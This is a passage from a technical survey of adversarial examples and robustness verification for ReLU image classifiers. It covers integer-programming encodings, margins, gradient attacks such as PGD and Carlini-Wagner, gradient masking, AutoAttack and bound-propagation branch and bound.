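Linear constraints on the logits cannot express this "at least one" condition. The points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the small network, where A is always 1, the label would be wrong both at B = 1.6, C = 0 and at B = 0, C = 1.6. Halfway between these points, B and C are both 0.8, so A wins. The wrongly labelled points therefore do not form a convex set, although the correctly labelled ones do.

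*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) covers targeted and untargeted searches with a set T of acceptable labels. T contains one label in a targeted search and every label except the original in an untargeted one. It can also fall between these, as when a loan applicant would accept either of two interest rates. One label in T must score at least as high as every label outside T, and the program needs a switch for each label in T to select that label. *Single Image*, a documentation page for Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify software, lists a setting for the target labels and another that inverts the selection. Selecting the true label and inverting the selection gives an untargeted search.

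A common shortcut is to fix one wrong label in advance. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) uses the runner-up, the second most likely label for the original image, and looks for the nearest input at which the runner-up's logit is at least as large as the true label's. This takes only one inequality, and every solution is either misclassified or tied. But the nearest adversarial example may have a wrong label other than the runner-up.

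In the small network, searching only for inputs where the runner-up wins can miss a change of label. Suppose the original input is −0.1 instead of 0, and x may still range from −1 to 1. The logits at −0.1 are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0.08, so C is the runner-up. C never exceeds 0.8, so a search restricted to C finds nothing, even though B wins whenever x is above 0.75.

Another option, used in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018), is to maximise the target label's logit minus the logit of the originally predicted label. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) points out that this is not the same as finding an input that gets the target label. If the original label's logit is 0, the target's is 2 and a third label's is 3, the difference is 2 but the third label wins. This result is fine for someone who wants any error, but a loan applicant who wants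 a particular decision needs all K − 1 inequalities.

### One joint program or one per label

The encoding of max-pooling also works for the largest competing logit. Each competing label j gets a 0-1 variable aⱼ, called a selector, and exactly one selector equals 1. Let lⱼ be the lower bound on zⱼ, and let Uⱼ be the largest upper bound among the other competing labels. The joint program for the largest margin is:

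maximise y − zₜ

subject to y ≤ zⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)·(Uⱼ − lⱼ) for every j ≠ t

the selectors aⱼ add up to 1

each aⱼ = 0 or 1

together with the constraints that encode the network. As in max-pooling, only the selected label's constraint limits y. The condition y ≥ zⱼ is unnecessary here, because the objective already pushes y up to the selected logit, and the best choice of selector is the largest one. To find the nearest adversarial example instead, the program minimises the distance and adds the condition that y exceed zₜ.

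*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a joint program of this kind. Its implementation converts the switches on the output variables into big-M constraints, with each variable's upper bound as M, or 100 if it finds no valid bound. If a variable given the default M could exceed 100, the constraint would exclude genuine inputs, and the solver might report a vulnerable network as robust.

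Turner, Chmiela and colleagues (2023), in *PySCIPOpt-ML*, avoid these constants altogether. They give each label a slack sⱼ, which is at least 0 and measures how far its logit falls below a common value y:

zⱼ + sⱼ = y for every label j

An SOS1 constraint allows at most one of a set of variables to be nonzero. This version puts one on each pair of selector aⱼ and slack sⱼ, and the selectors again add up to 1. Then y cannot be below the largest logit, because some slack would be negative. And y cannot be above the largest logit either, because every slack would be positive, so every selector would be 0 and they could not add up to 1. So y equals the largest logit. The encoding is correct even without bounds on the logits, but the relaxation ignores SOS1 constraints, so the solver has to enforce them by branching.

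*Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* proposes a third encoding, which adds one ReLU per competing label and requires

the sum of ReLU(zⱼ − zₜ) over all j ≠ t to exceed ν

for some small positive ν. The sum is positive exactly when some competitor beats the true label. This needs up to K − 1 extra switches, the same number as the joint program. But ν limits the total rather than the margin. With ten labels and ν = 0.9, an input qualifies if one competitor leads by slightly more than 0.9, or if all nine lead by slightly more than 0.1.

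The alternative to all of these is to solve K − 1 separate programs, one per competing label:

maximise zⱼ − zₜ

Each program compares the true label t with one competitor j and ignores the others, because zⱼ > zₜ is enough to make the true label lose. The largest margin is the largest of the K − 1 results. To find the nearest adversarial example, each program instead minimises the distance subject to zⱼ > zₜ, and the solution with the smallest distance is the nearest example.

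Separate programs have no selectors, so their relaxations are tighter. Suppose two competing logits can each range from 0 to 2 and both equal 1. With both selectors at one half, the joint program's constraints allow y = 1 + 0.5·2 = 2, although neither logit exceeds 1. Separate programs avoid this slack and can run in parallel. But a digit classifier requires 9 solves and a classifier with 1,000 labels requires 999, and these solves repeat much of the same work.

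The joint program differs less from K − 1 separate programs than it seems to, because a solver that branches on the selectors first splits it into the same K − 1 problems. The solver keeps one incumbent for all of them, so a large margin found for one label helps it discard the others. Separate programs can get a similar benefit if they are run in sequence, with each restricted to margins above the best found so far. A sensible label to start with is the one whose logit has the highest upper bound.

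Which version is faster has to be tested. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FormuEvo*, stress that equivalent integer programs can differ in running time by orders of magnitude, and that constraints once considered good practice can interfere with a modern solver's simplifications. They had language models rewrite formulations repeatedly, using the solver's running times and statistics as feedback. Across their test problems, which included neural network verification, the best rewrites made the solver up to 5.5 times faster.

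### Ruling out labels before the search

Bounds on the logits often let the program drop some labels before solving. As with the inputs to max-pooling, it can drop any label j whose upper bound is below the lower bound of another label i. This loses no adversarial examples even if i is also a wrong label, because i then beats the true label whenever j does.

In the small network, with x between −1 and 1, B ranges from 0 to 2 and C from 0 to 0.8, while A is always 1. The joint program starts with two selectors:

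y ≤ B + 0.8·(1 − a_B)

y ≤ C + 2·(1 − a_C)

a_B + a_C = 1

C's upper bound of 0.8 is below A's value of 1, so C cannot win. B is the only remaining competitor, which forces a_B = 1 and removes the need for selectors. The problem reduces to the earlier one of maximising B − A, which has a maximum of 1 at x = 1. If the bounds had also ruled out B, they would have proved the network robust without any search.

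Comparing the ranges of two logits can fail to rule out a competing label when the logits move together. If the true logit is 1 + h and a competing one is h, where h lies between 0 and 5, the ranges are 1 to 6 and 0 to 5. They overlap, yet the competing logit is always exactly 1 lower. Bounding the difference zⱼ − zₜ directly is therefore better, and it is easy when the last layer is linear, because the difference is then also a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.

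In Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of digit classifiers, solving tended to be faster when bounds eliminated more labels. Average solve time ranged from 3.52 seconds per image for a network with 6.57 labels eliminated on average to 312.43 seconds for one with none eliminated. The networks also differed in training and in the number of unstable ReLUs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of eliminating labels.

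Tjeng and colleagues also report results for one small convolutional architecture, trained and tested at four perturbation sizes. All figures except the adversarial error are per-image averages.

| Largest change per pixel | Competing labels eliminated | Unstable ReLUs | Adversarial error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.57 | 121 | 4.38% | 3.52 |
| 0.2 | 5.84 | 116 | 10.68% | 7.32 |
| 0.3 | 4.57 | 151 | 25.79% | 5.13 |
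| 0.4 | 2.67 | 173 | 48.98% | 5.07 |

The number of eliminated labels falls steadily, but the solve time rises and then falls. The adversarial error may explain part of this. At 0.4, the network misclassifies almost half the images, either unchanged or after an allowed change, and for these images the solver only has to find one misclassified input. Eliminating labels matters most when no such input exists, because the solver then has to rule out every competing label.

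### Ties and required margins

Solvers do not handle strict inequalities because a problem that contains one may have no solution. In the small network, for example, B wins outright at every point above the tie at x = 0.75, but there is no nearest input among them.

The usual remedy is to require a margin of at least some fixed number κ:

zⱼ − zₜ ≥ κ

With κ = 0, the program accepts ties. In the small network, the nearest solution is x = 0.75 + κ/4, so κ = 0.01 moves it from 0.75 to 0.7525. If κ is greater than 1, there is no solution in the allowed range.

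If κ = 0 and the program has no solution, the true label wins strictly everywhere in the perturbation set, but a solution may be only a tie. If κ is positive, any solution is a genuine error, but the lack of one shows only that the margin never reaches κ. Setting κ = 0 therefore suits a proof of robustness, and a small positive κ suits an attack. Maximising the margin removes the need to choose κ, because it returns the margin itself.

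Published methods treat ties differently. Bosman and colleagues call a network robust at an input only if the largest margin is below 0, so a tie counts as a failure. MIPVerify, the software of Tjeng and colleagues, is less strict than the definition in their paper. According to its *Interpreting the output of find_adversarial_example*, the target's logit only has to be at least as high as the highest non-target logit, within the solver's tolerance.

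A positive κ must also exceed the small constraint violations that solvers tolerate, or it has no reliable effect. Turner and colleagues describe the same problem for decision trees, where an input must fall strictly on one side of each threshold. Their software requires no gap around the threshold by default, so an input very close to it may be assigned to either side. A larger gap prevents this but can exclude valid solutions, including the best one.

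The 20% lead that Fischetti and Jo required for the wrong digit d is a ratio instead of a difference:

z_d ≥ 1.2·zⱼ for every j ≠ d

The ratio condition works for their networks because the last layer also consists of ReLUs, so no output is negative. The one exception is an input that sets every output to 0, which meets the condition as a tie. On ordinary logits, which can be negative, the condition can hold even when d loses. For example, if z_d = −1.1 and another logit is −1, d has the smaller logit but still meets the condition, because −1.1 is greater than 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2.

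The ratio also changes when the same constant is added to every logit. Logits of 2 and 1.5 meet the 20% requirement, while 12 and 11.5 do not, although softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases. Using the difference between logits avoids this problem, but the difference depends on their scale. Doubling every logit doubles the margin without changing the predicted label, so κ = 0.1 may be strict for one network and trivial for another.

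*Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* argues that conditions like Fischetti and Jo's are too restrictive to prove robustness. In the small network, if x may range only from −0.78 to 0.78, B reaches at most 1.12, which beats A but falls short of the required 1.2, so the program has no solution even though an adversarial example exists. Fischetti and Jo also chose in advance which wrong digit the network must output, which excludes adversarial examples with other wrong labels. Neither restriction mattered for their purpose of constructing convincing errors.

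A joint program with selectors already provides a non-restrictive condition for misclassification, so the survey seems too pessimistic in calling this an open problem. The survey also says that Tjeng and colleagues left the condition in the form "different from", which is true only of their distance problem. Their yes-or-no version compares the true logit with the largest competing one, and they give the constraints for that maximum.

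Someone looking for a counterfactual may want a margin, since an application that barely passes could fail after a small change. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) includes an adjustable margin beyond the decision threshold. A minimum probability p for the wanted label k can be enforced by requiring k's logit to lead the others. With two labels, the exact condition is a lead of at least log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.9. With K labels, it is enough for k to lead every other label by log((K − 1)·p/(1 − p)). For ten labels and p = 0.9 that is about 4.4, though some inputs reach this probability with a smaller lead.

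*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) chooses the margin from data. It scores each label by the largest other logit minus the label's own, so a low score means a clear win. It then finds a threshold q such that a chosen share of the correct labels on held-out examples, say 95%, score q or less. In the simplest version of the method, the wanted label of a counterfactual must score at most q and every other label must score above q. These conditions reduce to K − 1 linear inequalities, one for each other label, which require the wanted label's logit to exceed that label's by at least |q|, or by strictly more than |q| if q is positive.

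### When the solver can stop

Gurobi's worked example *Adversarial Machine Learning* uses two solver settings to end the search early when the only question is whether an adversarial example exists. One setting stops the search when the incumbent's margin is positive, because an adversarial example has been found. The other stops it when the bound reaches zero, because no positive margin is possible. A bound of exactly zero still allows a tie, so anyone who counts ties as failures has to wait until the bound falls below zero.

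In the small network, trying x = 0.9 gives B = 1.6 and a margin of 0.6. This is enough to answer yes, even though x = 1 gives a larger margin.

With a separate program for each competing label, one positive margin is enough to show that some competing label can win. Showing that none can win requires an upper bound on the margin at or below zero for every competing label. Gurobi's example tests only one wrong label, so a negative result there shows that this label cannot win, but another could.

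Bosman and colleagues note that an adversarial example found within distance ε remains valid for any larger ε. Likewise, a proof that none exists within ε also holds for every smaller ε.

The solver has fewer chances to stop early in the nearest-example problem. Finding one solution gives an upper bound on the smallest distance, but the solver must still rule out all closer solutions. Pal and colleagues observe that solvers can spend a lot of computation on this proof after finding a valid counterfactual. An applicant may not care whether a slightly smaller change exists, so the solver could reasonably stop once the gap between the best distance found and the lower bound is small.

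### Maximising the loss

Attacks and training methods often use cross-entropy instead of the margin. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the true label. Writing dⱼ = zⱼ − zₜ for each competing label's lead over the true one, it equals

L = log(1 + the sum of e^(dⱼ) over all j ≠ t)

The loss is a convex but nonlinear function of the logits, so maximising it is not a mixed-integer linear program. Minimising it would be easier, because a set of tangents could approximate the curve from below and the solver would lower the loss until it met the highest tangent. When we maximise, the tangents don't help because they only bound the loss from below.

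The margin m is the largest of the dⱼ, so the sum is at least e^m and at most (K − 1)·e^m. This gives

log(1 + e^m) ≤ L ≤ log(1 + (K − 1)·e^m)

With two labels both sides are equal, which confirms that the two objectives agree. The table shows how they can differ with three labels.

| Competing logits minus true logit | Margin | Cross-entropy | True label wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −5 | 1 | 1.32 | No |
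| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.78 | No |
| 0.1 and −5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | No |
| −0.1 and −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.03 | Yes |

The first case has the larger margin and the second has the larger loss, because cross-entropy adds up the contributions of both competitors. The last two cases are more troubling, because a search that chose between them by maximising the loss would select the correctly labelled input and miss the adversarial example. A loss above log K guarantees an error and a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct label, but between those values the loss alone does not determine whether the label is correct.

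The margin is therefore the better objective for deciding whether an adversarial example exists. Gurobi's example takes the margin as its objective, removing the final softmax to work on the logits directly. Some gradient attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, do something similar.

Maximising the margin also gives a rough estimate of the worst-case loss. If the largest margin is m, the worst-case loss lies between the two limits above, which differ by less than log(K − 1), or about 0.69 for three labels, 2.20 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. In the small network, the largest margin is 1, so the worst-case loss is between 1.31 and 1.86. Its true value is 1.41, and x = 1 maximises both the margin and the loss.

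A piecewise-linear approximation of the loss gives a more accurate figure. Strong and colleagues suggest adding layers to the network that approximate nonlinear objectives. For cross-entropy, the logarithm can be dropped from the search because it increases whenever the sum inside it does. This leaves a sum of K − 1 exponentials, each depending on one variable.

The program can approximate each exponential with straight segments that join points on its curve. The segments lie on or above the curve, so the program's optimum is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the true loss at the input it returns is a lower bound. If the points are 0.5 apart, the segments overestimate each exponential by at most 3.2%, and therefore the loss by at most about 0.03. The segments require extra switches. If each dⱼ ranges from −5 to 5, each exponential needs 20 segments, which 19 additional ReLUs can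 encode, so a classifier with ten labels needs 171 additional ReLUs.

The other option is to use a nonlinear solver. Turner and colleagues' package passes functions such as the sigmoid and tanh to the solver SCIP without linear approximation. The exponentials in cross-entropy could be treated the same way, though the solver would then have to handle their curvature as well as the binary variables.

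The extra effort is worthwhile only when the loss itself matters. The main example is robust training, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its worst-case loss. Tjeng and colleagues note that computing this loss exactly can be slow, so training methods usually use an estimate instead. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which can be below the true worst case, while certified training uses an upper bound, which can be above it.

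## Gradient attacks: fast search without a guarantee

A gradient attack only has to run the network forward and then backward, as in training, but it computes gradients with respect to the input instead of the weights. An integer program needs an encoding of every layer, bounds for the ReLUs and a solver that may run for hours. Gradient attacks also work on any differentiable network, including those with sigmoids or attention layers, which have no exact linear encoding. Images and starting points are independent, so a graphics processor can handle them in large batches.

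Gradient attacks work on networks far too large for exact search. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a classifier with 1,000 labels and 268,203 input numbers (299 × 299 pixels in three colours). In one extreme case, they changed the label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. To find provably nearest adversarial examples for *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues had to train a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units.

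If the goal is only to show that a classifier is vulnerable, a successful attack is as good as a solver's answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence.

### From one step to many

The simplest attack takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear function with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Moving each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The change has size ε in the l∞ norm however many coordinates there are, but its effect grows with their number. If 784 pixels all have weights of size 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the output rises by 7.84. Random changes of ±0.1 mostly cancel out and typically move the output by about 0.28.

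Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that trained networks behave almost linearly near an input. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore uses the gradient of the loss L in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x))

For a linear classifier with two labels, this attack finds the exact worst case in the l∞ norm. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, a nonlinear network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

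A ReLU network is exactly linear only within one activation pattern. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM-perturbed versions lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The gradient at the original image can therefore become inaccurate before the FGSM step ends.

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an l∞ perturbation set, it works as follows:

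1. Pick a random point in the set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every coordinate by a small fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Move any coordinate that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If time allows, restart from another random point and keep the best result.

Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist this attack and then measured how much the attacker gained from extra steps and restarts. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

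| Attack | Steps per run | Runs per image | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Subtracting the last column from 100% gives a lower bound on the adversarial error. The strongest attack gives a bound of 10.7%, while FGSM alone gives 4.4%. Using 20 runs instead of one takes 20 times as much computation and finds adversarial examples for another 2.5% to 2.8% of the images.

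### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner look for the nearest input that gets a chosen label k. A gradient method cannot easily enforce the condition that k wins, so they turn it into a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f = max(0, largest other logit − logit of k)

The penalty f is zero exactly when class k has the highest score or ties for it, which is also when the K − 1 inequalities of a targeted integer program hold. In the untargeted version, the goal is to raise the margin, so a gradient attack and a solver can have the same objective and differ only in how they search.

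If the constant c is too small, the label does not change, and if it is too large, the search gives too little weight to distance. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w, which can be any real number. They also start from several random points near the image, since a single descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

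Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the best, the logit difference, gave results about three times better than the worst, cross-entropy, which was the usual choice at the time. The average gradient of their cross-entropy penalty was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but about 1/2 at the closest adversarial example. A penalty weight c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the adversarial example.

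### The universality hypothesis

The loss has many local maxima, and PGD could stop at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points in the set, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Researchers had noticed something similar in training, where different local minima tend to have similar losses.

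From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every such attack. They compare this with cryptography, where a cipher has to withstand only attackers with a realistic amount of computing power. Nearly all large-scale machine learning relies on gradients, so they treat gradient methods as the limit of what a realistic attacker can use. They concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist, but expect gradient methods to have trouble finding them.

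Carlini and colleagues took their comparison with provably nearest examples as support for the hypothesis, because the Carlini-Wagner attack usually came close to the optimum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, found evidence against it. They picked two digit images for which PGD found no adversarial example from any of 100,000 random starts, and the losses clustered as tightly as Mądry and colleagues had described. Their attack first computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small region and follows the slope of those bounds, then runs ordinary PGD from the point it reaches. From the same 100,000 starts, it found more than 50,000 adversarial examples.

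Clustered losses are therefore poor evidence that PGD has come close to the true maximum. Wang and colleagues chose images on which the two attacks disagreed, so their experiment does not measure how common such cases are. One could also defend the hypothesis by arguing that bounds over a region carry more information than the gradient at a point, but a network tested only with PGD could still have inputs with higher loss that PGD missed.

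### Local maxima and flat regions

An attack can get stuck in both ways on the small network. The input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the label changes from A to B when x rises above 0.75. Suppose the attack starts at a random point and takes small steps that increase the margin.

| Start | Slope of the margin | End of the search | Final margin | Share of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −0.8 | x = −1 | −0.2 | 50% |
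| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | Where it began | −1 | 25% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4 | x = 1 | 1 | 25% |

Below 0, moving left raises C, so the search ends at a local maximum at x = −1, where A still has the highest score. Between 0 and 0.5, both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero. Only starts above 0.5 lead to an adversarial example. Larger steps would not help, because the gradient never points right below 0.5. Targeting B doesn't help either, since B is constant until x reaches 0.5. FGSM starts from the original input, x = 0, and does not move if the software follows the usual convention of setting a ReLU's slope at 0 to zero.

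A random start succeeds with probability 1/4. Ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, so at least one succeeds about 94% of the time. The gradient is still useful, because a random guess has only a 1/8 chance of landing in the region where B wins.

Restarts can help much less when there are many inputs. Suppose ten inputs each behave like x, and the label changes only if all ten end up on the right. A random start then succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million, and ten starts raise the chance only to about one in 100,000. Real networks are usually easier to attack, because many different combinations of pixel changes can cause an error.

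Croce and Hein (2018) note in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* that uniform samples from a high-dimensional ball nearly all lie close to its surface. In 784 dimensions, the inner 99% of an l2 ball's radius contains only about 0.04% of its volume. They therefore choose each sample's distance from the centre uniformly, so that some samples fall near the centre.

Carlini and colleagues looked at cases where the attack's result was much farther from the original input than the nearest adversarial example was. In these cases, the gradient at first pointed away from the nearest example. A small step towards that example before the descent fixed the problem, but random steps helped little. They knew which direction to step only because a complete solver had already found the nearest example.

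If N independent random starts all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of all possible starts would succeed. For 100,000 starts, that is 0.003%. This limits how often a random start leads to an adversarial example, but does not show that none exists. The two images from Wang and colleagues had adversarial examples that 100,000 random starts missed.

### Masked gradients

Researchers call it gradient masking when a network is vulnerable but its gradients are useless to an attacker. The scale of the logits alone can cause it. The gradient of cross-entropy weights each competing logit by its softmax probability. Multiplying every logit in the small network by 1,000 doesn't change its predictions, but at x = 0.6 A then leads B by 600, and B's probability is about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A cross-entropy attack that starts there no longer moves,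 and the attack's chance of success from a random start falls from 25% to about 14%. An attack on the margin is unaffected as long as it uses only the gradient's sign.

*Defensive distillation*, an early defence, worked largely in this way. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant and then removes the division, which leaves very large logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the logits again, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and made the network give their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) shows that ordinary networks can have the same problem. When the Carlini-Wagner attack used softmax outputs or cross-entropy instead of logits, its success rate fell to 88.62% on a network trained without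 regularisation, and the loss was exactly zero on every image where it failed.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, using a different workaround for each cause of the unusable gradients.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
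| A step with no usable derivative | Cleaning up the image before classifying it | Run the step normally, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | Transforming each image at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long computation | Repeatedly adjusting the image before classifying it | Change variables so that the gradient bypasses the loop |

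They also list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- Some images resist attack even when the allowed change is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation set does not raise the success rate.

The small network shows the fourth sign, because PGD started at x = 0 always fails while one random guess in eight succeeds. But a network without these signs may still have obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

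### AutoAttack and current practice

An attack can also fail because someone chose a poor step size or the wrong loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
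- Auto-PGD with a rescaled margin, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the nearest adversarial example, aimed at the same nine labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that tries up to 5,000 inputs and uses no gradients.

Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross an l∞ set. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. The rescaled margin is the ordinary margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with a slightly different divisor for targeted attacks. In the small network at x = 0.6, it is −0.6 whether or not we multiply the logits by 1,000.

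Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the model's own paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

The four attacks miss different errors. On one classifier of small colour photographs, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly labelled, while the version with the rescaled margin left none. On another, FAB found no errors, and Square Attack did better than either version of Auto-PGD. Square Attack, which uses random search, also did best on Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, the kind of network that inspired the universality hypothesis. It left 88.56% of images correctly labelled, against 90.57% for both versions of Auto-PGD, so it found errors that these gradient attacks missed.

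AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust classifiers. But Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that includes diverse attacks, a check that they have converged, and *adaptive* attacks designed for the particular defence. AutoAttack covers the first two, but its settings are fixed, so it cannot adapt to a new defence. A strong evaluation in 2026 therefore combines the full AutoAttack with at least one serious adaptive attack.

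Some evaluations run only part of the package. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. Its accuracy figures are about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's, a small difference in the classifiers' favor. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticize unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets more generally, and offer a benchmark that ranks attack implementations under the same conditions.

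Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack tests a single ε and does not show how close it comes to the worst case. When they varied ε, 17 defences on a benchmark of small photographs moved by at least five places in the l2 ranking. Their alternative combines attacks that search for the nearest adversarial example, and so gives results for every ε at once. In the l2 norm, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences with 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

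Scionis and colleagues compare each combination with the best result from a large pool of attacks. This comparison shows when one attack is weaker than the others, but it cannot reveal adversarial examples that every attack in the pool misses.

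## Specialised branch and bound, and stronger formulations

A failed gradient attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, and a MIP solver that could prove it may run for hours. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that searching over activation patterns is right but a general MIP solver is the wrong tool for it. Activation patterns suit a systematic search because there are finitely many of them, and a linear program can find the exact worst input within each one.

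They attribute the solver's slowness to three causes. It does not exploit the fact that its constraints describe a neural network, so it uses generic methods such as the simplex algorithm. It does not use the results of gradient attacks, which take little compute. And it runs mostly on CPUs, although GPUs are much better suited to neural networks.

The point about gradient attacks is slightly overstated, since a solver can use a PGD result as its first incumbent. But a general solver cannot exploit what many failed attacks have in common, and BaB-Attack, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, relies heavily on doing so.

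### Bound propagation

A general solver bounds each part of the search space by solving a linear program. Bound propagation gets a similar bound by substitution, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it.

Suppose we want an upper bound on B − C = 4·h1 − 0.8·h2 for the small network, with x between −1 and 1.

1. h1 has a positive weight, so we need an upper limit on it. The top edge of its triangle gives h1 ≤ 0.25·(x + 1).
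2. h2 has a negative weight, so we need a lower limit. Since h2 = ReLU(−x), the line h2 ≥ α·(−x) is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. We take α = 0, which gives h2 ≥ 0.
3. Substituting both limits gives B − C ≤ x + 1.
4. The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, so B − C is at most 2.

This bound is exact, because B = 2 and C = 0 at x = 1. A slope of α = 1 would have given the looser bound B − C ≤ 1 + 1.8·x, which reaches 2.8.

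In a deeper network, the same substitution runs backwards from the output, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + c. If each input may move by up to ε from its original value x̂, its maximum is a·x̂ + ε·(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + c, which can be computed without a solver. The lines depend on bounds for each ReLU's input, which the method computes the same way, starting from the first layer.

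*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) names CROWN as a typical method of this kind. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bound. The best slope can lie between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a network with a shortcut connection has the output −x − 2·h2, which equals −|x|, so its maximum is 0. Replacing h2 with its lower line gives (2α − 1)·x. Both α = 0 and α = 1 yield a bound of 1, while α = 0.5 yields the exact maximum, 0.

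### Branch and bound on a GPU

Splitting a ReLU into its on and off states creates two subproblems, each with an added constraint. The verifier α,β-CROWN includes these constraints in bound propagation by giving each one a nonnegative multiplier β.

In the small network, the substitution above gives B − A ≤ x, so B − A can be at most 1. Now consider only the part where h2 is on, which means that x ≤ 0. There −x is never negative, so adding β·(−x) to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid:

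B − A ≤ (1 − β)·x

The bound is still 1 with β = 0, but falls to 0 with β = 1. The true value in this part is −1, since B = 0 whenever x is at most 0.5. The remaining gap comes from using bounds on h1's input, −1.5 to 0.5, that were computed before the split.

The whole search runs roughly as follows:

1. Compute bounds for every unit once, adjusting the slopes α.
2. Bound the margin. If the bound is below zero, the network is robust and the search ends.
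3. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into an on part and an off part.
4. Bound the margin in all the new parts together on the GPU, adjusting the multipliers β, and discard every part whose bound is below zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no part is left or time runs out.

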